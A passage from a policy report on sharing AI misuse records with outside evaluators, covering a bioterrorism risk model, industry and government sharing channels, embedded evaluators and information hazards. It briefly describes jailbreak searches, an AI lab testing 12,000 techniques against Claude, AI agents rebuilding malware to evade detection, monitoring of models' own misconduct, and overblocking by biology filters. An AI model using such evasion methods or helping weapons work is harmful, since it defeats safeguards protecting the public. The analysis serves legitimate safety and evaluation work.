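With the test's own weights, the average is 0.63 + 0.05 + 0.04 + 0.03 = 0.75. With the observed weights, it is 0.18 + 0.15 + 0.16 + 0.03 = 0.52. The same model gets a higher average with the test's weights because the test consists mostly of factual questions, which the model answers well but users seldom ask.

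Suppose the next model scores 0.8 on practical problems instead of 0.3. The average with observed weights rises only from 0.52 to 0.57, because few users ask for this kind of help. But if practical problems are what usually stops an attacker, the new model is far more dangerous. If experts judge help with practical problems to be 20 times as harmful as the other kinds, multiplying their share by 20 gives them about 69 per cent of the total weight, and the average rises from 0.38 to 0.72.

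Multiplying frequency by severity gives a weight of zero to any task that no developer has seen, however severe the consequences. Averages also hide bottlenecks. If an attacker needed one success in each of the four types of task, and the successes were independent, the chance of completing all four would rise from 5.4 to 14.4 per cent with the new model, no matter how often other users ask for such help. It is therefore safer to publish the score for each type of task, with its frequency and estimated severity, and to keep testing rare but severe tasks regardless of the average.

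### From a test result to a risk estimate

Severity weights have to come from somewhere. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, offers a way to turn test results into expected deaths. Righetti, who works at the research organisation GovAI, considers one threat: an individual or a group of up to five people who engineer a virus and cause an epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths. He multiplies six inputs:

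expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D

| Input | Meaning | What misuse data could add |
|---|---|---|
| A | Number of people with a given education and enough money | Very little, since education and income statistics are better |
| L | Share who could make a known virus in a laboratory | Where people get stuck, but rarely whether they succeed |
| O | Share who could also overcome real-world obstacles such as detection | How people hide and divide their work |
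| R | Share of those able people who would try in a given year | Signs of intent, seldom proof |
| E | Chance that a release becomes an epidemic | Almost nothing |
| D | Deaths if it does | Almost nothing |

A test result affects L and O. If a trial finds that a model enables an extra 10 in every 100 science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, Righetti raises L for this group from about 1 to 11 per cent. In his scenario, the model must also help people write attack plans that expert judges consider satisfactory.

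With both conditions met and no new safeguards, the number of people able to carry out such an attack rises elevenfold, from about 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, from 0.15 to about 1 per cent, because Righetti thinks the newly able people, most of whom have no doctorate in laboratory biology, are less likely to try. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. These figures are very uncertain, and the 90 per cent range for the 1 per cent estimate runs from 0.15 to 13 per cent. Six subject experts and five experienced forecasters who reviewed the work gave somewhat lower estimates, with the yearly chance rising from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent.

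Developers' records look more promising for estimating R, the number of people who would put at least a month of effort into turning a virus into a weapon, than for any other input. Righetti rates the public evidence for R as low and notes that national security agencies may have private data. R also matters because doubling it for everyone doubles the expected deaths. But to estimate R from chat records, a developer would have to know which accounts belong to the same person, what that person intended, and how many capable people use its models. The published cases don't show intent clearly enough for this. They also concern scientists with suspected links to states, whom Righetti leaves out of his calculation.

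Records could be more useful for estimating how long people persevere, which L depends on. Righetti assumes that of those who spend one month trying to make a biological weapon, 32 per cent would continue for three months, 16 per cent for six and 8 per cent for a year. He drew on past terrorist plots and a survey of experts, and roughly checked the figures against how long people keep up diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships. The time between the first and last messages of a serious misuse attempt would measure perseverance much more directly. An analyst would still have to allow for bans, because a user the company removed after three weeks might otherwise have continued for a year, and may well be continuing with another model.

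### Anthropic's conventional-weapons evaluations

Anthropic has connected cases and tests most directly for conventional weapons, where it built evaluations alongside its September 2026 report. This is a sensible place to start because some of the conventional cases are unusually complete. In the Yemeni rocket case, Anthropic could see the goal, the help Claude gave and something of the outcome. A test designer can turn that into a realistic engineering problem. The biological cases give test designers much less information.

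These evaluations show that a developer can work on cases and tests side by side, but not that the cases made the tests better. To find out, Anthropic could have one team write a test from the cases and another write one without seeing them, run both tests on the same model, and check which result better predicts what later users manage to do. An outside evaluator would need access to the cases to judge whether the tests represent them fairly. Even a good result for rockets would be limited evidence for biology, where a user may not know for months whether the model's advice worked.

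### Would tests built on cases miss the worst attacks?

The strongest reason for doubt is that the worst attempts are too rare to learn from. Righetti's central estimates imply that someone capable of releasing an epidemic virus would attempt it roughly once every 130 years without AI help, and about once every 20 years with it. A developer could keep perfect records for a decade and never see such a person. The historical databases don't fill this gap, since none of the 89 biological plots that Gupta and colleagues counted caused 100 or more casualties. Evaluators will have to keep imagining the gravest attacks. But less capable people should be far more numerous, and evaluators may still learn a lot from them about how someone behaves after a refusal or looks for a second model.

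Past users also had weaker models, and people ask for what they think a model can do. The influenza researcher might have asked a stronger model to design the whole study. Replaying the old messages to a new model would miss such requests, because each message responded to the weaker model's output. Evaluators should keep the user's goal, knowledge and resources, and let a participant or an AI agent pursue the goal from the start with the new model.

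Zhang objects more broadly that catalogues of attackers' observed behaviour, such as MITRE ATT&CK, work well for hacking, where attacks are common and leave traces, but suit new kinds of harm less well, because evaluators have to think about people who have not acted yet. He is right that a test made only from known cases would be a poor guide to new ones. But when experts imagine attackers, they are biased towards what they find plausible, and it took real cases to show that expert scientists were seeking this kind of help through hidden accounts. It makes sense for experts to choose the worst outcomes to test for, and for evaluators to use real cases to correct the experts' assumptions about how people would use a model to cause those outcomes.

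Evaluators can check whether this works by building a test from cases that a developer found before a certain date and seeing whether it covers the tasks, the ways of splitting work and the combinations of models in cases found later. If the test keeps missing these in later cases, evaluators are fitting it too closely to past ones. Five published biological cases are too few for this check, so evaluators would need a regular supply of new ones.

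## What do outside evaluators receive today?

Outside evaluators mostly receive access to models, and sometimes documents about how a developer tested and protected them. None of the main arrangements that were public by late November 2026 gives an independent evaluator of chemical or biological risk a regular supply of misuse records. AI companies exchange some of this material with each other, and Anthropic passes findings from its investigations to governments, but everyone else depends on what the companies publish.

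### The agreement among AI companies

The closest thing to a regular supply of misuse data is an agreement that members of the Frontier Model Forum signed in March 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI take part. Sharing is voluntary, and the Forum built legal and technical systems so that members can exchange sensitive material without giving up intellectual property or breaking competition law. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a simpler earlier effort, in which the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published its threat reports.

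The agreement covers three kinds of information. Vulnerabilities are flaws that let someone get past a model's safeguards, for example with a jailbreak. Threats are attempts to manipulate a model or gain unauthorised access to it, and members can share details of the people and methods behind them. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone develop a CBRN weapon.

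Some misuse data fits these categories better than the rest. A prompt that defeated a biology filter is clearly a vulnerability, and the chikungunya platform was probably a threat, because it gave scientists covert access to models. But a scientist in a permitted country might open an ordinary account and ask for help with dangerous virology, without any tricks. That involves no exploited flaw or unauthorised access, and if the model refuses, the conversation doesn't reveal a capability either. Members may share such cases anyway, but the Forum's public descriptions don't make clear that the agreement covers them. Test designers need these cases because Anthropic's published biological cases include none like them.

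Member companies of the Frontier Model Forum may use the information they receive for only nine purposes, all related to safety and security. One is model evaluation, so a member could try a shared jailbreak in its own red-teaming or turn a shared case into a benchmark question. Another is safety research that would "enable independent capability and safety evaluations". The Forum therefore accepts that this information can improve tests, including independent ones, but independent evaluators can't receive it. At best, a member could build a test from shared information and let an outside evaluator run it, but the evaluator would have to trust the member's choice of cases.

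In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum called the first year's results promising and said the exchange had helped companies make their models safer, but gave no examples or numbers. Outsiders can't tell how much of the material concerned biology or chemistry, or whether any of it changed an evaluation.

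Under the agreement, the Forum developed datasets for testing how models handle dual-use prompts, along with guidance on how models should respond. The datasets are the most relevant product for evaluators, but the Forum has not said whether the prompts came from real users or were invented by experts. Real prompts would bring misuse data into the tests, whereas invented ones would have the same weakness as existing benchmarks.

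The Forum plans to extend the agreement to companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier AI developers. It also wants to open channels to governments and distribute tools too sensitive to publish, which could eventually give outside evaluators access to the datasets. Starting with other developers makes sense if the aim is to stop a platform that moves from one company's models to another's. But the Forum's founding mandate was to set up sharing between industry, civil society and government, so evaluators have a reasonable claim to be included.

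### Government testing institutes

In August 2024, the US government's testing body, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The UK's AI Security Institute gets access on a voluntary basis, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. As publicly described, these arrangements help governments learn what a model can do but don't provide information about who is trying to misuse it.

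In September 2026 the British institute's access became less certain. Anthropic had not given the institute Claude Mythos 5.1, saying the model was available only to certain American organisations. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee but added that his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

Later that month, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to withhold new models from the institute until American authorities had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) linked the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on 22 September. A British official confirmed to Bloomberg that the office had made the request (*Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models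 from UK agency*).

A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to secure its own systems first and had followed this policy with every new frontier model. If so, either American testers finished with Astra before the British institute tested it, or the government made an exception.

The request was for a delay, but the reports gave no end date. The British government said the institute was still working closely with the United States and both companies. Since the new models had already launched, the institute could presumably use them as an ordinary customer, but ordinary customers don't get versions with the safeguards removed.

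The reported request did not mention misuse data. Still, it suggests that a developer's own government could interrupt voluntary sharing at short notice, which is a risk for any plan to supply cases regularly across borders.

Governments receive some misuse data through another route. Anthropic passed its findings on the chikungunya platform to government authorities it did not name. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, reported that the company had shared all its findings with authorities, industry partners and "peer AI safety organizations". That last group might include a body that designs tests, but Leong doesn't identify one. The authorities might be police or intelligence agencies, which would use a case to find the people involved. Nothing in these accounts shows that they would pass the case on to a testing institute,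 which would need it for a different purpose.

Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab has been promised funding and model access, but it is not another channel for sharing misuse data. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced £100 million of government money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's half consists of computing power, model credits and access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic promised credits, model access and technical support. Google DeepMind will contribute research collaborations and hopes to provide model access as well.

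None of these commitments includes misuse data. The lab's initial work is to detect outbreaks earlier and develop vaccines and treatments faster, so it needs this data less than an evaluator does. But it will work closely with government biosecurity agencies and might later want to know which biological projects people bring to AI models.

### What private evaluators ask for

SecureBio has tested several OpenAI models before release, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and publishes the terms on which it works. It asks for a model as close as possible to the one customers will use. It also asks for a version without safety filters or safety training, to measure what someone could do after getting past the safeguards. SecureBio does not list misuse data among its requests.

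SecureBio's terms also protect its independence. Developers may ask it to remove confidential business information from a public report, but they can't remove unfavourable results. SecureBio itself withholds anything that could help someone cause harm. If it thinks its access to the model was inadequate, it says so in the report, but this disclosure wouldn't cover a lack of information about how people misuse the model.

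SecureBio also withholds one set of tasks from everyone and doesn't give developers the solutions to its other private tasks, so that they can't train a model to pass. This is sensible, but because developers also keep their user records private, nobody can fully compare the tests with real misuse. For a full comparison, SecureBio would have to show a developer all its tasks, the developer would have to show SecureBio its records, or a third party would have to see both.

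Researchers who study evaluators' access have also paid little attention to misuse data. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reviews published evaluation reports and earlier proposals, and sorts access into three levels. At the lowest level, an evaluator can question the model and read its answers. The middle level adds limited access to the model's internal workings, and the highest gives full access to them. Each level also comes with more information about how the developer trained, tested and protected the model.

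Charnock and colleagues list that information in detail, and a few items are close to misuse data. Even an evaluator with minimal information would learn which types of incident the developer tracks. One with comprehensive information would receive red-teaming transcripts and the adversarial prompts used to train the model to refuse. Some of those prompts might have come from real users, but the list doesn't include users' conversations, case reports or counts of misuse attempts. A developer could therefore provide everything at the comprehensive level without telling the evaluator anything about the people who try to misuse its models.

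Evaluators also have little time. According to Charnock and colleagues, external evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, while the European Union's code of practice for AI developers suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations. A week is too short to read thousands of messages from a case like the influenza one, design a test around them and run it. Evaluators would need misuse data well before they receive the model, which should be possible because the records concern earlier models.

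### Outside reviews of risk reports

An outsider can check the developer's argument that a model is safe instead of testing the model. Anthropic makes this argument in a risk report every three to six months. It removes some passages before publication, and in February 2026 it redacted an entire appendix. Its reviewers can see more of the report than the public can.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has done several of these reviews. In 2025, Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of an assessment of the risk of sabotage by AI models, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). For the February 2026 report, METR checked the section on the risk of AI automating research. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR received five passages missing from the public version, a draft of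 an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR also tries to tell readers where its conclusions rely on evidence they can't see.

METR's reviews are a useful precedent for misuse data. A reviewer could read the case files behind a claim about biological risk and publish a judgment without revealing their contents. But METR's reviews covered sabotage and automated research, where the evidence is mostly about models and company procedures.

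SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, after a pilot review of the previous report. SecureBio has much less freedom than METR. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators, with METR in the highest and SecureBio in the lowest. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic may still require redactions.

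SecureBio usually publishes its own reports on the models it tests, which is hard to reconcile with needing Anthropic's approval here. Reviewing a chapter is different from testing a model, so SecureBio may not be breaking its rules. But if it found that the misuse data contradicted the chapter, Anthropic could stop it from saying so. Anthropic says that after this review it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish.

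Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is part of the company's governance, could also request an outside review. Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had the power to do this for the August report but had not used it, and thinks it should at least do so next time. A review requested by the trust might be more independent than one arranged by management, though the reviewer would still need access to the relevant records.

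### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. Evaluators had been asking for this. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model can't reveal dangers that arise during its development or use inside the company. Apollo, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, was mainly concerned with a model escaping human control. Testing a finished model also reveals little about how customers misuse it, but embedded evaluators can help with that only if the developer gives them access to its misuse records.

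Anthropic has not let outside evaluators read conversations in which someone tries to misuse Claude. METR has the deepest access to Anthropic of any outside evaluator. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. Reuters reported that customer data remained off limits, along with legally privileged information and details of the models' architecture. Misuse conversations are customer data, so METR can't read them. It is less clear whether METR can read the reports that Anthropic's investigators write about those conversations.

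Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some information would help malicious actors or competitors. Anthropic wants evaluators to examine that information privately and publish their conclusions. This is a good argument for showing them misuse data, which could be especially helpful to malicious actors if made public. Customers' privacy is a separate obstacle, though a much smaller one for counts of misuse cases than for the conversations themselves.

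According to its *How we protect confidential information* (2026), METR lets researchers see transcripts only from models they are authorised to work on, restricts which programs can run on staff computers, and monitors for unauthorised access. These measures were designed to protect developers' secrets and would be a starting point for protecting misuse data, but METR's description of its own security is not a substitute for an independent inspection.

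OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. None of them specialises in biosecurity. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the initial work concerns whether models behave as intended during training and internal use, and whether safeguards catch them if they don't. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but thought the arrangement fell short of Altman's promise of employee-level access.

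OpenAI will, however, let evaluators see some records of misconduct by its models. Apollo will receive examples of behaviour that OpenAI's monitoring systems flagged, and METR will see monitoring records from the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Sharing records of customers' misconduct would be harder because customers have privacy rights. But OpenAI has accepted that outsiders can judge a monitoring system better if they see what it flagged.

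The terms also show how a company might control what evaluators say about misuse data. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm something, Apollo can tell readers and explain how this limits its conclusions. A similar rule for misuse data would let the public know that an evaluator had found something relevant, even if the details stayed secret.

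Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Faculty has some relevant experience. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) lists Faculty and Anthropic as the source of computational biology tasks used to test Claude Opus 4. But Anthropic pays for Accenture's evaluation work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. This conflict of interest would be particularly awkward with misuse data, because the evaluator might have to report that its business partner had missed a dangerous user.

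Informal contact is another way for evaluators to learn what developers see, but it is risky for employees. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that OpenAI had dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this. Either way, the dismissals could make other employees reluctant to discuss misuse cases without a formal agreement that protects them.

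### What the public can read

Evaluators without a private arrangement have to rely on public reports. Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse covered eight months and was its third since March 2025, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*. At that rate, an evaluator might wait half a year or more for new cases, and those may not include any that concern biology.

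Companies also use misuse data to justify decisions that outsiders can't fully assess. Amodei defended Anthropic's strict biology filters in a public reply to a critic, which Mowshowitz reprinted in October 2026. He cited worrying results from uplift trials and possible bioweapons attempts that the company had blocked, and admitted that the filters stop so much harmless work that biologists joke about them. Outsiders can find some evidence of this overblocking by talking to biologists, but they would need the misuse data to judge the filters' benefit.

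The August risk report contained a rare set of counts from an eleven-month period when Anthropic's biological filters were switched off on platforms where contractors rated Claude's answers. The company had not recorded the alerts the filters would have produced. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* reported that the gap affected about 133 million exchanges and a pool of roughly 50,000 contractors. Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 search the exchanges for high-risk biological content.

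The model flagged 1,197 exchanges, or about 1 in 110,000. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from red-teaming. People individually read the remaining 62 external conversations and a sample of 30 from the red-teaming. They found no clearly concerning malicious use and only a handful of potentially dual-use conversations.

These numbers are more useful than an isolated count because they show how many exchanges Anthropic searched and why it dismissed most of the flags. But they are weak evidence about ordinary users, since the contractors were paid and knew that the company wanted their ratings. They also leave out any malicious exchange that Sonnet 5 missed. Anthropic could publish the same kind of breakdown for customer traffic without releasing any conversations.

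Developers describe their tests, the other half of the comparison, in the reports they publish when they release a model. Even detailed reports leave out a lot. Reed and colleagues applied STREAM, a reporting standard proposed by McCaslin and colleagues, to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed available in spring 2025. Of 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were at best partly met, and no report met the remaining seven.

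None included an example question from a chemical or biological benchmark. Anthropic, for instance, described a private test of 33 questions on bioweapons, but readers couldn't tell whether the questions tested recall of facts or the ability to plan a project. They also couldn't tell whether any question resembled what the scientists in the published misuse cases had asked Claude to do. An example question with the dangerous details removed would have helped.

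Missing details in a developer's report can also hide a model's progress. OpenAI's o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 per cent on a virology test in which the model had to choose one correct answer. SecureBio later gave them a harder version that required every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 per cent while o1 scored 35 per cent. Readers of OpenAI's report could have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology, because the report didn't explain how the easier format might affect the result.

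Outsiders can sometimes fill such gaps. Reed and colleagues used other studies to supply the expert scores missing from Gemini's report. Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test. Outsiders could not fill a gap in misuse data this way, because only the companies have the records.

These three reports came out before STREAM, and developers may have improved since. But STREAM has no criterion for evidence that real users resemble the attacker in a test's threat model. A further criterion could cover whether the developer compared the test with its misuse data, and the results.

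The table lists the channels as of late November 2026.

| Channel | Who receives the information | What they receive | Is misuse data included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Six AI companies | Jailbreaks, information on threats and dangerous capabilities | Yes, in some forms |
| Anthropic's reports to governments | Authorities it has not named | Findings from investigations | Yes, but testing institutes may not receive them |
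| Government testing | CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute | Access to models, with possible delays for the UK | Not in the publicly described terms |
| UK AI Biosecurity Lab | The lab's researchers | Computing power, credits, model access and technical help | No |
| Private testing before release | SecureBio | Models, with and without safeguards where the developer agrees | Not in SecureBio's published terms |
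| Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports | METR and SecureBio | For METR, redacted passages and answers to questions; for SecureBio, a narrow review of the chemical and biological chapter | None announced |
| Work inside Anthropic | METR | Internal systems, without customer data | No raw conversations; access to written case reports is unclear |
| Work inside OpenAI | Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce | Models, training data and some records of models' behaviour | No; the initial work concerns the models' own conduct |
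| Public reports | Anyone | Selected cases, some counts and test results | Yes, mostly as summaries |

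## What harm could come from sharing the data?

Developers have some good reasons to keep misuse data from outside evaluators. A leaked record could help someone build a weapon or avoid detection, and it could ruin an innocent scientist's career. But these risks come from different parts of the data, and sharing only a table of counts poses very few of them.

### What biologists learned about dangerous knowledge

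An information hazard is a risk that arises when true information reaches people who could use it to cause harm. Biologists faced such hazards long before chatbots existed, and *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) examines how well they handled them.

In 2001, Australian researchers looking for a way to control mouse populations reported that they had added a gene to the mousepox virus and that the altered virus killed vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so critics feared that someone could make a vaccine-resistant smallpox in the same way. Others thought the paper was useful because it showed that a vaccine might not be enough and prompted work on smallpox drugs.

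In another case, secrecy caused the harm. In 2013, researchers reported what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins could not neutralise. They withheld its genetic sequence so that nobody could use it to make the toxin, but this also prevented most other groups from working on a treatment or checking the claim. When other laboratories eventually received samples, their results contradicted the original findings about both the sequence and the antitoxins.

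Lewis and colleagues conclude that both openness and secrecy can backfire. They recommend disclosing information in whatever way most favors defenders over attackers. They also suggest asking how much the information adds to what is already widely available, and how hard it would be for an attacker to discover it alone.

### Dangerous science in the records

McCaslin and colleagues count three kinds of detail as information hazards: how to acquire a chemical or biological weapon, how to accomplish critical parts of an attack, and little-known facts about specific pathogens. Raw conversations could contain all three. Users may supply the hazardous details themselves, since Anthropic notes that researchers sometimes disclose secrets to Claude by accident. A conversation can therefore be dangerous even if the model refused every request. A leak could also expose one country's unpublished research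 to another.

Many records may add little to what is already public. Wain-Hobson complains that recipes for dangerous engineered pathogens have been online for 14 years. But scientific papers seldom explain the practical know-how needed for laboratory work, and Lewis and colleagues think that lacking it may be an important barrier to misuse. A conversation in which someone gets stuck and then solves the problem could contain that know-how. Evaluators would most like to see this kind of conversation because it shows where a model's help makes a difference, so the records that are more useful to them are also more dangerous to share.

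Actor profiles and counts contain no laboratory detail, and case reports needn't contain any either.

### Ideas can be dangerous without the details

The alarming result of the mousepox experiment can be stated in one sentence, without any laboratory procedure. A case report could likewise give someone an idea by describing which project worried the developer. Attention to a threat can also be hazardous, since according to Lewis and colleagues, American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own biological programme.

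Counts carry some of this danger if the developer breaks them down by pathogen. If a table showed that most serious attempts involved one virus, a newcomer would learn which virus others find promising. Counts by type of task, such as drafting documents or analysing data, would reveal much less and still help an evaluator choose what to test.

The danger also depends on who is likely to read the data. Lewis and colleagues argue that sharing an easily discovered idea does little harm if the only attackers are a few experts, who probably know it already. But if there are many unskilled attackers, even an easy idea could help some of them past an obstacle. This is a reason to be more cautious with public reports than with a briefing for a few evaluators.

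### How detection works

Attackers already work hard to study safeguards. In one case in Anthropic's September 2026 report, an AI lab that wanted to copy Claude's reasoning tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique. Most failed, but the lab used the successful techniques in a larger attack. A leaked collection of working jailbreaks would spare the next attacker that search. In another case, a Russian espionage group used AI agents to check whether security products recognised its malware and to rebuild it until they no longer did. Groups like this could exploit information about detection within hours.

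Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators with access to a company's safety classifiers would learn about weaknesses that adversaries could exploit if the information leaked. An evaluator could also misuse the access or accidentally reveal one company's secrets to another. Records that show which message triggered a classifier pose the same danger. Conversations without that information are safer, although the point where a conversation stops may hint at which message triggered the classifier.

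A jailbreak is much less dangerous once the developer fixes the weakness it exploits, but it may still work on another company's model. Counts of misuse attempts reveal little about what a developer can detect unless they are very low. If a developer reported finding no attempts of some kind all year, anyone who had made several would know they had gone undetected.

Charnock and colleagues also list damage to a company's reputation among the risks of giving evaluators more access. Such damage would harm the company but wouldn't endanger the public. An embarrassing record, such as one showing that the company missed a dangerous user for months, may be especially useful to an evaluator.

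### Investigations in progress

When the operator of the chikungunya platform came back after being banned, the new activity gave Anthropic's investigators a clearer picture of the research. If the operator had learned what Anthropic could see, it might have moved elsewhere or hidden its work better. Sharing any record that identifies a live case carries this risk, even if the record is a short summary without technical content.

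Most of the danger passes when the investigation ends, so a developer can reduce it by waiting. Anthropic published the chikungunya case about four months after the first bans. A similar delay would hardly affect the design of an uplift study, but it would matter more for testing whether current safeguards stop current attackers.

Anthropic released details about hacking cases that it withheld for biology cases. It published internet addresses and domain names that some groups had used, and WDBO reported that the document also included snippets of malicious code and prompts. This fits the advice to favour defenders, because a company can block a malicious address the same day, while few readers could do anything useful with the name of a virology institute.

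### Scientists under suspicion

Anthropic withheld the scientists' names in its biological cases partly because identifying them could expose them to harm. The press described the cases less carefully. Volz wrote of "several potential plots", though he noted that the purpose of the research was unclear, and the Washington Examiner called it weapons development. A named scientist would have found it very hard to correct that impression.

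Sharing records that have been investigated less thoroughly would put more innocent people at risk. In the earlier invented example of a misuse filter, about 100 of the 108 people still under suspicion after a very good investigation were innocent, and a leak of that list would harm them. Some people on the list might also be in danger from their own governments, for instance if they had revealed details of a state research programme to an American company.

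Sharing names could harm scientists even if the data never leaked. If one company wrongly flagged a virologist and gave the name to the others, the virologist might lose access to every leading model. Wain-Hobson quotes an academic who worried that companies like Anthropic could decide which research is dangerous and shut it down.

Raw conversations carry the most risk of identifying people, and privacy law restricts their release partly for this reason. Removing names may not be enough, because the research topic can identify someone if only a few laboratories work on a particular gene in a particular virus. Actor profiles and case reports can also identify people, as can a count that includes only one person. Test designers rarely need to know who these people are.

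### Tests that leak into training data

If a developer trains a model on the tasks in a test, the model's score no longer shows what it can do. Suppose a model can complete 40 per cent of a test's tasks. If a fifth of the tasks leak into its training data, and it then completes all of those and 40 per cent of the rest, its score rises to 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 100 = 52 per cent.

This mistake would make the model look more dangerous than it is. A leak from a test of safeguards is worse, because a classifier trained on the leaked requests would look more effective than it is, so the developer might release an unsafe model.

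SecureBio has several defences against leaks. It puts canary strings (distinctive pieces of text) in its tests so that it can search for public copies. It also compares how models score on its ordinary tasks and on the set it withholds from everyone. In the example above, the model would score 52 per cent on the ordinary tasks and about 40 per cent on the withheld set, which would reveal the leak. Developers receive only summary statistics, so they can't tell which tasks their model failed, and SecureBio forbids them to train on any part of its tests.

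These defences work less well for tests built from real cases, because the developer may already have trained its classifier on the original conversations. An evaluator could avoid this by using one company's cases to test another company's model, as long as the two companies hadn't exchanged them. There are also few serious cases, and an evaluator can't replace a leaked case by writing a new one. Counts and actor profiles are much safer in this respect, since they help an evaluator design a test without supplying its questions.

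### How the risk grows with each recipient

Suppose each organisation that receives the data has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it in any year, independently of the others. With 20 recipients, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18 per cent. Over five years it is about 63 per cent. The 1 per cent figure is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. If better security cut each recipient's risk to 0.1 per cent, the yearly chance of at least one leak would fall to about 2 per cent.

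Leaks would probably be correlated, because recipients may use the same software or attract the same hackers. In the extreme case, if all 20 recipients used one shared system with a 1 per cent yearly chance of a breach, and the data could leak no other way, the yearly chance of any leak would be only 1 per cent. A shared system would be a more attractive target, but its yearly risk would have to reach 18 per cent to match the combined risk of 20 independent systems at 1 per cent each.

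Correlation between leaks is harmful if the developer has split a sensitive case between two recipients so that neither half is useful alone. If each recipient had a 1 in 100 chance of a leak each year and the leaks were independent, the chance of both halves leaking in the same year would be 1 in 10,000. If both recipients relied on the same system and it was the source of the leaks, the chance would be 1 in 100.

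If all 20 recipients held only counts, the yearly chance of a leak would still be 18 per cent, but a leak would do far less damage. A developer could also give raw conversations to two recipients and counts to the other 18. The yearly chance of the conversations leaking would then be about 2 per cent.

### What secrecy costs

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, reviewed the evidence on AI risks with guidance from more than 100 experts. They found that legal constraints and information hazards make it difficult to assess how AI affects chemical and biological risks. Relevant data is often classified, especially if it concerns how states use AI, and some evaluators withhold their results entirely. The first edition, from January 2025, had warned of much the same gap, because key evidence about malicious actors, the technical obstacles they face and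 the safety assessments of AI models was confidential to prevent misuse.

Bengio and colleagues add that easier data-sharing between "relevant actors" could help identify and address biological threats, but they don't specify which data or which actors. They also describe an unresolved debate about whether AI mainly makes experts more efficient or enables novices, a question that misuse data could help answer.

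According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outsiders have also done little to check whether safeguards are good enough for a clearly defined threat model, even though companies routinely report misuse. A shortage of data may partly explain this.

Secrecy lets mistakes go uncorrected, as it did with the botulinum toxin. If Anthropic misjudged how much Claude helped the influenza researcher, no outsider has the evidence to correct it. Secrecy also makes warnings less believable. Philipp Hennig of the University of Tübingen, whom Wain-Hobson quotes, was irritated by AI company employees who hint ominously at internal findings that nobody else can see. Officials who share his irritation might ignore a warning that turns out to be true.

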